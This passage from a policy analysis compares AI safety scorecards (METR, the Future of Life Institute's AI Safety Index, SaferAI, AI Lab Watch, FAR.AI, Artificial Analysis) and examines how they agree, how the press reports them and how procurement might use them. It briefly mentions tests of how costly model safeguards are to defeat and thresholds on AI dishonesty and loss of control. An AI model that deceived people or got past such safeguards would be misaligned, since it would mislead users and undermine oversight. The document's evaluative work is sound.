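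| Company | All nine elements | Halting counted once | Only the six elements that some companies lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six leaders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon | 89% | 100% | 83% |
| Magic | 78% | 88% | 67% |
| xAI | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| Naver, NVIDIA | 56% | 63% | 33% |
| Cohere | 44% | 50% | 17% |

The scoring method hardly changes the order, so it matters fairly little to anyone who wants only a rough ranking. But it changes the percentages a great deal. Cohere can get either half or a sixth of the marks for the same document, and a headline writer would treat those two results very differently.

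Frameworks with equal totals can also differ in content. Naver's and NVIDIA's both have five elements, but share only the three that every company has. Naver's other two are conditions for halting a release and a timetable for tests, while NVIDIA's are protection against theft and conditions for halting development. Comparing totals can't settle which framework is better, because that depends on which risks one worries about.

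The largest omission from the scores is depth. G42 and Google DeepMind both get nine out of nine, but METR records that G42's framework covers only biological threats and cyberattacks, while Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation, AI that automates AI research, and AI that works against its developers' intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes further differences among frameworks with similar headings. Companies define risk levels differently, test at different intervals, and leave different safety margins between the test result that triggers a warning and the point at which the model becomes dangerous. One company may promise to delete a dangerous model, while another promises only to pause work on it.

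xAI's framework is a good example of how little a tick can mean. METR counts it among the nine frameworks that contain capability thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of xAI's thresholds concerned loss of control over an AI system, and the company would satisfy it if its model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. The framework did not connect this number to any particular scenario or safeguard. A stricter scorer might have refused the point, and a looser one could say that xAI at least gave a number, which most companies avoid.

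The count also goes out of date. METR's table describes the frameworks as of December 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's. By the end of April 2026, Anthropic was on version 3.2, and Google DeepMind and Meta had also published new texts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. All four are among the companies with nine out of nine. A yes-or-no item on halting development would not capture most of this, because a company keeps the point as long as its framework gives any conditions for halting.

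METR warned readers that each policy is unique and that some differ substantially. But it had done the hard part of turning checklists into scores by reading twelve long documents and sorting their contents under common headings.

### The EU Code in the AI Safety Index

The EU Code of Practice has only partly become a scorecard. The Future of Life Institute prepares large evidence tables for its AI Safety Index and sends them to a panel of experts, who grade each company. In the tables for the December 2025 edition, the first column lists measures from the Code, and each company has its own column.

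In the row on how much risk a company will accept, for example, the Future of Life Institute summarised Measure 4.1 of the Code, under which signatories set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk. The rest of the row showed panel members that Anthropic described its thresholds mainly in words, that xAI had set some numerical ones, and that the institute had found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Other rows pair the Code's measures on identifying and modelling risks and on safeguards and security with what companies have written. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) similarly puts the Code's rules on independent evaluators beside what companies disclosed about outside tests of particular models, such as GPT-5.

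The Index thus uses measures written with a regulator in mind as a reference for a public grade, but it is not a scored version of the Code. The institute took its indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, and added the Code's measures for comparison. In the July 2026 edition, it extended the comparison to the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. It calls all this a "baseline reference" that sets no thresholds for grades, and the experts use their own judgement.

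The grades suggest that panel members do more than check companies against Measure 4.1. xAI's numbers should have helped it in such a check, but the July 2026 panel gave xAI a D for its safety framework and Anthropic a B-minus. It is hard to tell how much the standard printed beside the evidence influences the experts, since the institute keeps individual grades confidential and does not require the experts to explain them. The standard probably has some effect, even though they are free to ignore it.

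The Index also uses the Code more directly, since one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has signed it. Another is whether the company joined the Seoul commitments. These indicators turn checklist items into scores nearly completely, although the experts still choose the weight. If a company complies with the AI Act in some other way, the indicator for the Code shows only that it has not signed.

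Readers may turn a checklist into a score themselves. The technology news site DIGIT, reporting on the Index's December 2025 edition, wrote that every company "scores well below" emerging standards such as the Code. The institute's tables give no grade for full compliance with the Code, but the phrase suggests that such a grade exists.

Other researchers have already done much of the work needed for a full conversion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores company frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of its criteria. A score of 10 percent means that the company barely mentions the subject, and 75 percent means that it covers the subject in substantial detail with minor gaps. A footnote notes that the criteria resemble provisions of the Code, and suggests that future work could align the two or use the criteria to help assess compliance. *Mapping Industry Practices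 to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* collects passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies and arranges them under the measures of a draft of the Code. It gives no scores and warns that it does not indicate legal compliance. Someone could produce a league table of compliance quite quickly by applying the first paper's percentage scale to the passages in the second.

Such a table would have one advantage over scores based on the British list, because the Code is meant as a minimum and falling short of it matters. It would also have two serious faults. The Code doesn't rank companies above the minimum, so any such ranking would be the scorer's own. Outsiders also see little of what the AI Office receives, so they could give a low mark to a company that had satisfied the regulator.

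### What happened after the scores

The texts and their dates establish that people turned these checklists into scores, and in the first two cases the reader can follow every step. It is harder to say how often this happens. A search for conversions will make them look more common than they are, because it finds the spreadsheets people made when they scored a list but misses the lists that everyone ignored, which left no record.

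The documents are a much poorer guide to whether companies reacted. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues made the publication of capability scaling policies their first priority in 2023, when five of the six companies they assessed had none. By December 2025 all five had published one, but each already had a reason to act other than its score. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and both had told the British government they were working on them before anyone scored the companies. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published only after promising to do so at Seoul. The public texts don't show whether a C or an F made any company act sooner or write a better policy.

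## How AI safety scorecards are built and how far they agree

The researchers who scored companies against the British and White House lists used existing text, whereas designers of a purpose-built scorecard have to write their own criteria. They also have to decide which companies to cover, what counts as evidence, who does the scoring and how much weight each part gets. Any of these decisions can change the ranking. If several teams decide differently and still produce similar rankings, readers have some reason to trust the result.

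### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since late 2024. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain.

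The experts grade each company against absolute standards, so all nine companies could in principle get an A. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute converts the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A-plus to 0 for an F, and publishes the averages.

The experts have to make some difficult judgements, such as how to grade a company's behaviour towards proposed safety laws. For Google DeepMind, the evidence in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) includes the company's opposition to SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, and the opposition of an industry group "with ties to Google" to a New York bill. An expert must decide whether opposing a particular bill is a safety failure at all, and how far a company is responsible for what its trade group does. Sensible experts could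 easily disagree on both questions.

The Future of Life Institute published these grades in July 2026:

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
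| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The industry scored lowest on "existential safety", meaning companies' plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The three leading companies did best on information sharing, the domain where a company can most easily gain marks by publishing something.

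Some differences between grades are tiny. The published letters are consistent with rounding down, so that a company needs at least 2.3 for a C-plus. OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C, which the institute shows as a drop from its C-plus in December 2025. If all seven experts graded all six domains and every grade counted equally, OpenAI would have kept its C-plus if about three of its 42 grades had been one step higher. Z.ai finished a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba, about the difference one expert would make by changing one or two grades by a step.

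Five of the nine companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The four that did not, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are also the four lowest-ranked. If responding were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Not responding may have lowered these companies' scores, because the institute uses the survey to fill gaps in the public record, although Z.ai responded and still got a D-minus. Another plausible explanation is that companies with little interest in safety don't answer surveys about it.

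The Index formally grades each company independently, but the institute that publishes it also ranks them. In its key findings, the institute reports that Meta "improved from 6th to 4th place", that xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and that Mistral came "dead last". In December, Meta and xAI had been two places apart even though both received a D.

The institute also tells each company how to "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort". It gives the three Chinese companies almost identical advice: publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and do more than follow government guidance. It advises OpenAI to stop its leaders from being able to overrule its safety advisory group, and xAI to build "a substantial safety team". A company could publish the policies quickly with a lawyer's help, but the advice to OpenAI would change who holds power inside the company, and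 building xAI's team would take more than modest effort and increase its spending.

### Sixty-five criteria for one kind of document

For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six researchers at SaferAI took a much narrower approach and read only twelve companies' safety frameworks, not their other publications. They had two main reasons. A framework is a commitment about the future, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies also publish far more than small ones, and could gain marks through volume alone.

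The researchers took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating (reducing) them, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total score. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Every company scored below 25 percent on this criterion.

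Each company gets one of seven marks, from 0 to 100 percent, for each criterion. Firm wording, such as "we will", earns a higher mark than loose wording, such as "we may consider". The researchers reason that a framework is useful to outsiders only if they can tell in advance what the company will do. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
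|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
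| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their practices over decades, and the researchers say that low scores may be natural for a young industry. To show what is already possible, they also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best mark that any company got on each criterion and adding these up. For example, the typical company scored zero on having a senior executive responsible for risk, but Anthropic got 75 percent, so the ceiling uses 75. The ceiling comes to 54 percent, so a company with the median score of 18 could triple it by matching the best competitor on every criterion.

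That is useful information for a regulator, because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a rival has already made it, but it is less useful as a measure of safety. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published their reasons and a suggestion for improvement. A company could copy many of these suggestions into its next framework, and the new document would score the same whether the company meant to follow them or was only gaming the scorecard.

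G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third, ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses. The framework could have scored well without any favouritism, because SaferAI's researchers were checking it against SaferAI's own view of what a good framework should contain. But the result suggests that a company can do well by learning what its examiners look for.

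### An unused rubric and an unmaintained website

In 2024, Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed a rubric for safety frameworks with seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but did not grade anyone with it. SaferAI's researchers objected that broad criteria such as "robustness" leave open which practices would satisfy them, and wrote their 65 specific criteria partly to spell those practices out. With broad criteria, an examiner can give credit for a good idea that no checklist mentions, but two examiners are also more likely to disagree.

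Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone, describing it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) as unfunded and "just me". He listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety, weighted them by importance and by how informative they were, and used public information to score companies on them. In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one that covered seven companies. He marked severely, with top scores of 5 percent for preparing to protect models against the most capable spy agencies and 70 percent for safety research.

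Stein-Perlman (2025) doubted his numbers from the start, writing in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. On the site, he told readers that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

He stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025. His notice gave no reason, and said he might return or hand the site to someone else. His online profile now describes his work as research on priorities for philanthropy, and lists the site as past work. He may have stopped because of his doubts, or simply because he found a job he preferred. Either way, a scorecard can influence companies over time only if someone keeps updating it, because a company has little reason to improve a score that nobody will revise.

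### Scoring models instead of companies

Two newer scorecards measure how AI models behave, which avoids some of the problems of grading documents. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, launched the first in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to defeat the safeguards that stop a model from helping with serious attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold, and two of the four models withstood everything FAR.AI tried.

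FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards at the same time. The standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, so FAR.AI can fairly argue that the others could meet it. It suggests that governments might require the standard when they buy AI. Known methods can defeat a model that fails, but a pass does not certify that a model is secure.

Other people had to supply the scores for the British list and METR's inventory, but FAR.AI issued its minimum standard and its ranking together, and hopes the two will turn security into "a race worth winning". A developer whose model meets the minimum has done enough to satisfy a government buyer, but the leaderboard still rewards it for making its model more expensive to attack than a rival's. This extra competition is probably healthy, because the leaderboard scores the protection itself and not a description of it.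 FAR.AI also plans to raise the standard as defences improve, so the level of protection the leaders reach will eventually become the minimum for everyone.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines two rates: how often a model refuses harmful requests, and how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would come first. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the harms are serious and almost everyone condemns them.

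Artificial Analysis says it built this scorecard from the beginning to help users and decision-makers choose models. It left out bias, manipulation and political preference, where people disagree about the right answer, and privacy, where the right answer depends on context. These omissions make the score more reliable but less complete. A hospital choosing a model, for example, may care more about patient privacy than about anything the score covers.

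Artificial Analysis chose the harms with help from industry partners, and developed the underlying list of risks with Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both make their own models. Companies know a good deal about how people misuse AI, so it makes sense to consult them. But they also have an interest in which risks appear on a scorecard, so readers should know they were consulted.

Neither of these scorecards covers how well a company guards against theft, whether its staff can safely report problems, or what it would do if a model in development turned out to be dangerous. A company could score very well on both without having a safety framework.

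### How far the scorecards agree

Five companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two rankings of these companies agree. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The calculation is based on the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks.

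| Company | Place in the AI Safety Index | Place in SaferAI's study | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 2. With n companies, the correlation is:

1 − (6 × sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The correlation here is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. That is high, but five companies can be ranked in only 120 different orders, and five of those would agree at least this well. Two scorers ranking at random would therefore agree this closely about once in 24 tries. Without xAI, the correlation falls to 0.8, and random rankings would do as well one time in six.

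The result also depends on very small gaps. In SaferAI's study, Anthropic and OpenAI are one percentage point apart, as are Meta and Google DeepMind. The correlation would be 0.8 if Anthropic and OpenAI swapped places, and 1 if only Meta and Google DeepMind did.

The Index also borrows its indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI, so agreement between the two scorecards is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if they were independent. The scorecards cover different periods, too. For example, SaferAI assessed a 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, while the institute collected evidence until June 2026.

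METR and SaferAI covered the same twelve companies, which allows a larger comparison. When the companies are ranked by how many of METR's nine elements they have, the correlation with SaferAI's ranking is 0.89. Six companies tie for first on METR's list, so each gets the average of the first six places, 3.5. Ties make the short formula inaccurate, so the calculation uses the difference between each company's place and the average place, 6.5, on both lists. Multiplying each company's two differences and adding up the products gives 119. The squared differences add up to 125 for METR's list and 142 for SaferAI's, so the correlation is 119 ÷ √(125 × 142).

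Twelve companies is still a small sample, but this result is much less likely to be luck. It suggests that a quick count of headings and a slow reading of the text put the companies in similar order, perhaps because a company that writes about more subjects also tends to write about them in more detail. But the percentages hardly agree. Counting headings gives both Anthropic's and Microsoft's frameworks 100 percent, while reading the text gives Anthropic's 34 percent and Microsoft's 18 percent. Either list shows roughly who is ahead, but the two give opposite impressions of whether the leaders are good enough.

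There is a little evidence that scores for documents and scores for models agree. The two models that withstood FAR.AI's attempts came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two companies in the AI Safety Index. But FAR.AI tested only four models, and two picked at random would come from those two companies one time in six.

### Why scorecards disagree

Financial firms have rated companies on their environmental and social records for much longer, and investors have long complained that the ratings conflict. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same companies and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71. It attributed 56 percent of the disagreement to measurement (agencies assess the same subject in different ways), 38 percent to scope (they include different subjects), and only 6 percent to weights (they differ on how much each subject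 counts).

No one has done the same calculation for AI safety, and there are too few companies for anyone to do it well. The three categories still help explain particular disagreements.

The scores for Meta and Google DeepMind show how differences in scope can make scorecards disagree. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, and the AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead, but SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that SaferAI looked only at frameworks, while the other two scorecards include things like safety research and reports on individual models. Meta's framework describes in more detail than Google DeepMind's how a disaster might happen and how the company would monitor a model after release. All three scorecards can be right, because Meta may have written a slightly better framework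 while doing less for safety overall.

xAI illustrates measurement. On analysing risks, SaferAI gave xAI 21 percent, the same as Anthropic, although it gave xAI only 5 percent for treating them. The Index's experts, by contrast, put xAI's framework well below Anthropic's. One grade for the whole document can hide the fact that a company is strong in one part of it and very weak in another. Cohere's case is more about judgement. It explained that it left out some severe risks because research on them was immature, yet SaferAI gave it no more than 10 percent for justifying what it excluded. A more sympathetic reader might have accepted the explanation.

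Weights affect rankings mainly when companies' scores are close. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, and Anthropic leads because of its governance score. If only the other three dimensions were averaged, OpenAI would lead with 33 percent to Anthropic's 29, and Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at 23. No choice of weights could raise Cohere's overall score to OpenAI's, because Cohere scores lower on all four dimensions. This fits what Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found, although critics of AI scorecards often complain about the weights first.

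They also noticed that an agency with a good opinion of a company tended to give it higher marks on separate subjects. Something similar could happen on an expert panel, whose members know which company they are grading and have probably followed it for years. Anthropic leads five of the Index's six domains. It may be better at all five, or its reputation in one may have raised its grades in the others. An institute could test for this by hiding company names from some of the experts, though most would recognise the documents.

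### Whether the scores are worth having

Scorecards save readers a lot of work. The twelve frameworks run to more than 100 pages, and SaferAI's researchers wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their marks. Few investors or members of parliament will read either, but many will look at a table. The Future of Life Institute also hopes that making practices "visible and comparable" will create "reputational pressure" on companies that would otherwise put profit first. Scorers must keep their methods fixed if comparing scores over time is to show that companies respond to pressure. SaferAI has promised to do so. An earlier edition of the AI Safety Index had 33 indicators and the latest has 37, so some changes in the grades may come from changes in the Index itself.

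Critics object that most scorecards grade what companies write. SaferAI's researchers agree that this is a serious limitation, noting that xAI promised in its framework to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. They add that a company can earn marks for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. They defend their scores on the grounds that companies should document these practices publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. This is a reasonable defence of low scores, but it doesn't justify trusting a company because its framework scored well.

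Testing models directly is a partial solution. It shows whether a model refuses harmful requests, so scorers don't have to rely on the company's promises. But outsiders can usually test only released models, and some of the worst risks involve models a company hasn't released yet. For those, documents and inspections are the main evidence available.

The weights are less of a problem if scorers publish the underlying marks. A reader who thinks governance should count for less can then quickly recalculate SaferAI's table. The AI Safety Index is harder to adjust. Readers can reweight its six domains, but they can't see how an expert weighed the indicators within a domain or how widely the experts disagreed. Publishing the range of grades for each company would solve much of this without naming the experts.

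False precision is the easiest fault to correct. When Stein-Perlman said he was unhappy with his numbers, a reader asked why his site had so many of them. He answered that they were "much better than nothing" and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Another reader asked what a score of 100 or 37 percent meant.

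A difference between 70 percent and 5 percent helps readers decide what to examine, even if nobody could defend the exact figures. Scorers could report companies as tied when their scores are as close as 0.88 and 0.87, because readers learn nothing from so small a difference.

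## How the press, buyers and investors use the scores

The publisher of a scorecard depends on readers to act on it. Most people who see the grades probably see them in the news. Far fewer are choosing an AI supplier or deciding whether to hold a company's shares, but companies have more reason to worry about these readers.

### News reports of the AI Safety Index

In December 2025, one article about the AI Safety Index appeared under two headlines. Tech Brew's headline, *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card*, referred to the industry as a whole. Fortune reprinted the article as Kulp's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025), with a longer headline that named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst possible grades for existential safety. This was accurate, but Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had also received an F in that domain. Fortune's editors may have left them out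 because fewer readers would recognise the names. If so, the embarrassment a low grade causes a company depends partly on how well known the company is.

The Independent's headline *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* is misleading, because nothing in the article identifies any company's AI as the most harmful. The study's experts graded how well companies manage risk, and only one of their six domains covers harm that AI is already causing.

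Kachwala (2025), in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, gave no grades or rankings. He reported for Reuters that companies' practices fell "far short of emerging global standards", quoting the new edition of the Index. His readers could not tell which company came first, but they learned that the industry had failed to reach a minimum, even though the Index has no pass mark. Journalists can evidently present a scorecard as a minimum standard, as well as the reverse.

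Coverage of the July 2026 edition was similarly mixed. Axios and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which introduces a radio interview, both opened with leading companies' retreat from their earlier safety promises. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* has a headline about the whole industry, but its first sentence begins with Anthropic's first place. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business technology buyers, leads with the highest grade.

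| Report | Edition | What it leads with | Gives companies' places | Explains what the grades do not measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kachwala, Reuters | December 2025 | Industry-wide finding | No | No |
| Tech Brew | December 2025 | Industry-wide finding | Yes | No |
| Kulp, Fortune reprint | December 2025 | Grades of three named companies | Yes | No |
| The Independent | December 2025 | "Most harmful" AI, then an industry-wide finding | Yes | No |
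| Axios | July 2026 | Industry-wide finding | Yes, with changes | No, but describes the scorers' views |
| AFP | July 2026 | Industry-wide headline, then a position | Yes, with changes | No |
| WBUR | July 2026 | Industry-wide finding | No | No |
| eWeek | July 2026 | Highest grade | Yes | Yes |

These eight reports are examples rather than a representative sample. They are also not all independent, because Fortune reprinted Tech Brew's article and WBUR interviewed the Axios correspondent.

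Most of the eight reports lead with the whole industry's failings and give the companies' ranking further down, which may weaken the ranking's effect. A company that comes fifth under the headline "everyone fails" is embarrassed along with its rivals, whereas a law school that dropped to the third tier ranked below many of its rivals. Six of the reports still give at least part of the order.

Readers get much less help with what the grades mean. eWeek explained that they are "not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production" and that a good mark for governance does not show how well a model resists attack. It recommended the Index as a guide to how suppliers run themselves, not as a ranking of products. Axios pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Without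 these warnings, readers of the other reports could easily take a C-plus as a measurement of how dangerous a chatbot is.

Some writers claim more than the grades support. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called Anthropic the "safest AI company in the world" because its C-plus was the highest grade in a comparison of nine companies. He meant it ironically, in a newsletter about a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. But it is easy to go from "highest grade" to "safest", and advertisers could do so without irony.

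Scorecards for models also attract comparative headlines. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The rest of his headline described open models, which anyone can download and modify, as faring worst.

### Changes of place

The institute itself told journalists how the companies ranked. It announced its summer 2025 edition under the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Its December headline, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), was about the whole industry, but the announcement also divided the eight companies into three "top performers" and five "stragglers". In July 2026, Axios and AFP repeated one of the institute's key findings when they reported Meta's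 rise and xAI's fall.

Those changes in rank are a poor guide to how the scores changed. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 scores for the five lower-ranked companies were so close that a small change in score could move a company several places.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score | Change of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 6th to 4th |
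| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | 5th, unchanged |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | 8th to 6th |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 4th to 7th |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 7th to 8th |

Meta's score improved, but it would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the scores of the companies just above it fell. Alibaba also climbed two places, though its score fell. DeepSeek's score fell slightly further than xAI's, yet DeepSeek dropped only one place, and neither Axios nor AFP mentioned its decline. A manager who wanted good publicity could reasonably conclude that passing a rival matters more than improving.

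Part of the general fall in scores may come from changes to the Index itself. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute added two indicators, one on how companies respond to serious safety incidents and one on military use of their AI. Companies could lose marks on either without having changed anything since December.

Reporters also make mistakes with rankings. AFP correctly placed DeepSeek just below xAI near the start of its report, then swapped DeepSeek with Z.ai further down, listing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. This was an ordinary slip, but it misreported both companies' results.

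### How companies answered their grades

Most companies did not respond publicly to their grades in December 2025. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meta and Anthropic, which had ranked first, gave no comment when Kachwala asked for one. xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently by automatic message.

Google DeepMind said that it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". A Google spokesperson used almost the same words with The Independent and also described the company's safety framework. OpenAI told Reuters that it shares its frameworks, evaluations and research, tests its models rigorously and invests heavily in safety research. The investment claim is harder to assess because the reported statement gives no figure. Neither company disputed a particular grade or promised to change anything in these statements. Their replies suggest that one use of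 published frameworks is to give companies something to cite to reporters.

Mistral, which came last in the Index in July 2026, told Axios that the method penalises open models like its own. It argued that businesses using these models can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models allow independent scrutiny and prevent a few companies from deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

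Mistral has a point about some of the indicators, such as whether a company protects its safeguards from people who retrain the model. That protection is much more difficult once anyone can download the model. But openness does not explain why Mistral came last. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, as AFP noted, and scored higher. Openness also does not stop a company from publishing a safety framework or answering a survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

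Tegmark sees the survey as evidence that companies care about their grades. He told Axios that it was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that more than half the companies now took part, when there had been little or no interest at first. But the share of companies responding fell from 63 percent in December 2025 (five of eight) to 56 percent in July 2026 (five of nine).

Five companies answered the survey for each edition, but not the same five. Kulp reported in December that Meta was the only American company that had not answered. By July, Meta had joined and xAI had dropped out. Meta's grade then rose and xAI's fell. This may reflect a reward for cooperating, since the Future of Life Institute counts participation in its survey as an indicator and the answers can earn further marks. Meta could also have started to take safety more seriously, which would explain both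 its participation and its higher grade.

Tegmark may well be right about the internal discussions, but he runs the organisation whose influence is in question, and outsiders can't check what managers say to each other. These discussions also may not lead to decisions.

### When a minimum becomes a contest

A business that reads about the Index can act on it without a formal procedure. eWeek advised purchasing and security teams to ask suppliers for current test results, independent testing where it exists, plans for handling incidents, arrangements for monitoring a model after release, and the reasons for any important change to a safety commitment. This seems a sensible way to use a grade, because a buyer with doubts about the company gets information about the product, and a supplier with a mediocre grade has a chance to give good answers.

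Public buyers have to follow written rules, so an observer can identify exactly where a minimum requirement becomes something bidders compete on. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.1* (2025), which governs how American federal agencies choose between bids for negotiated contracts, contains two methods that treat quality very differently.

Under the "lowest price technically acceptable" method, the agency sets out its requirements and checks whether each bid meets them. It must then award the contract to the cheapest bid that does. Officials may not rank the bids on anything except price.

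Under the tradeoff process, the agency may choose a more expensive bid because it is better. It must tell bidders in advance which factors will affect the award, how important each one is, and whether the non-price factors together count more than price, less, or about the same. If it pays more, it must record why the benefits are worth the extra money.

An agency can use the same list of safety practices under either method. Bidders compete on the list when the agency gives them credit for doing more than the minimum.

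European Union law similarly distinguishes selection criteria, which determine whether a bidder is fit to compete, from award criteria, which determine who wins. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, award criteria must relate to what the authority is buying, and the authority cannot use them to judge a bidder's general corporate policies. A grade for a whole company would therefore be hard to use as an award criterion, but a test of the model on offer would fit much better.

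### One tender, scored both ways

Suppose an agency wants an AI assistant for its staff. It lists ten safety practices and requires bidders to follow at least six. Four companies bid, and the agency tries each method on the same bids.

For the contest, each practice earns 5 points, up to 50. Price also earns up to 50 points, according to this formula:

price points = 50 × (lowest acceptable price ÷ bidder's price)

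| Bidder | Practices | Price | Pass or fail | Safety points | Price points | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | $1.3 million | Passes | 45 | 38.5 | **83.5** |
| B | 7 | $1.1 million | Passes | 35 | 45.5 | 80.5 |
| C | 6 | $1.0 million | **Passes and wins on price** | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 4 | $0.8 million | Fails | – | – | Excluded |

Awarding points for safety instead of grading it pass or fail changes the winner from C to A. American officials can make a tradeoff without a formula like this one, but they still have to decide whether three more safety practices are worth $300,000.

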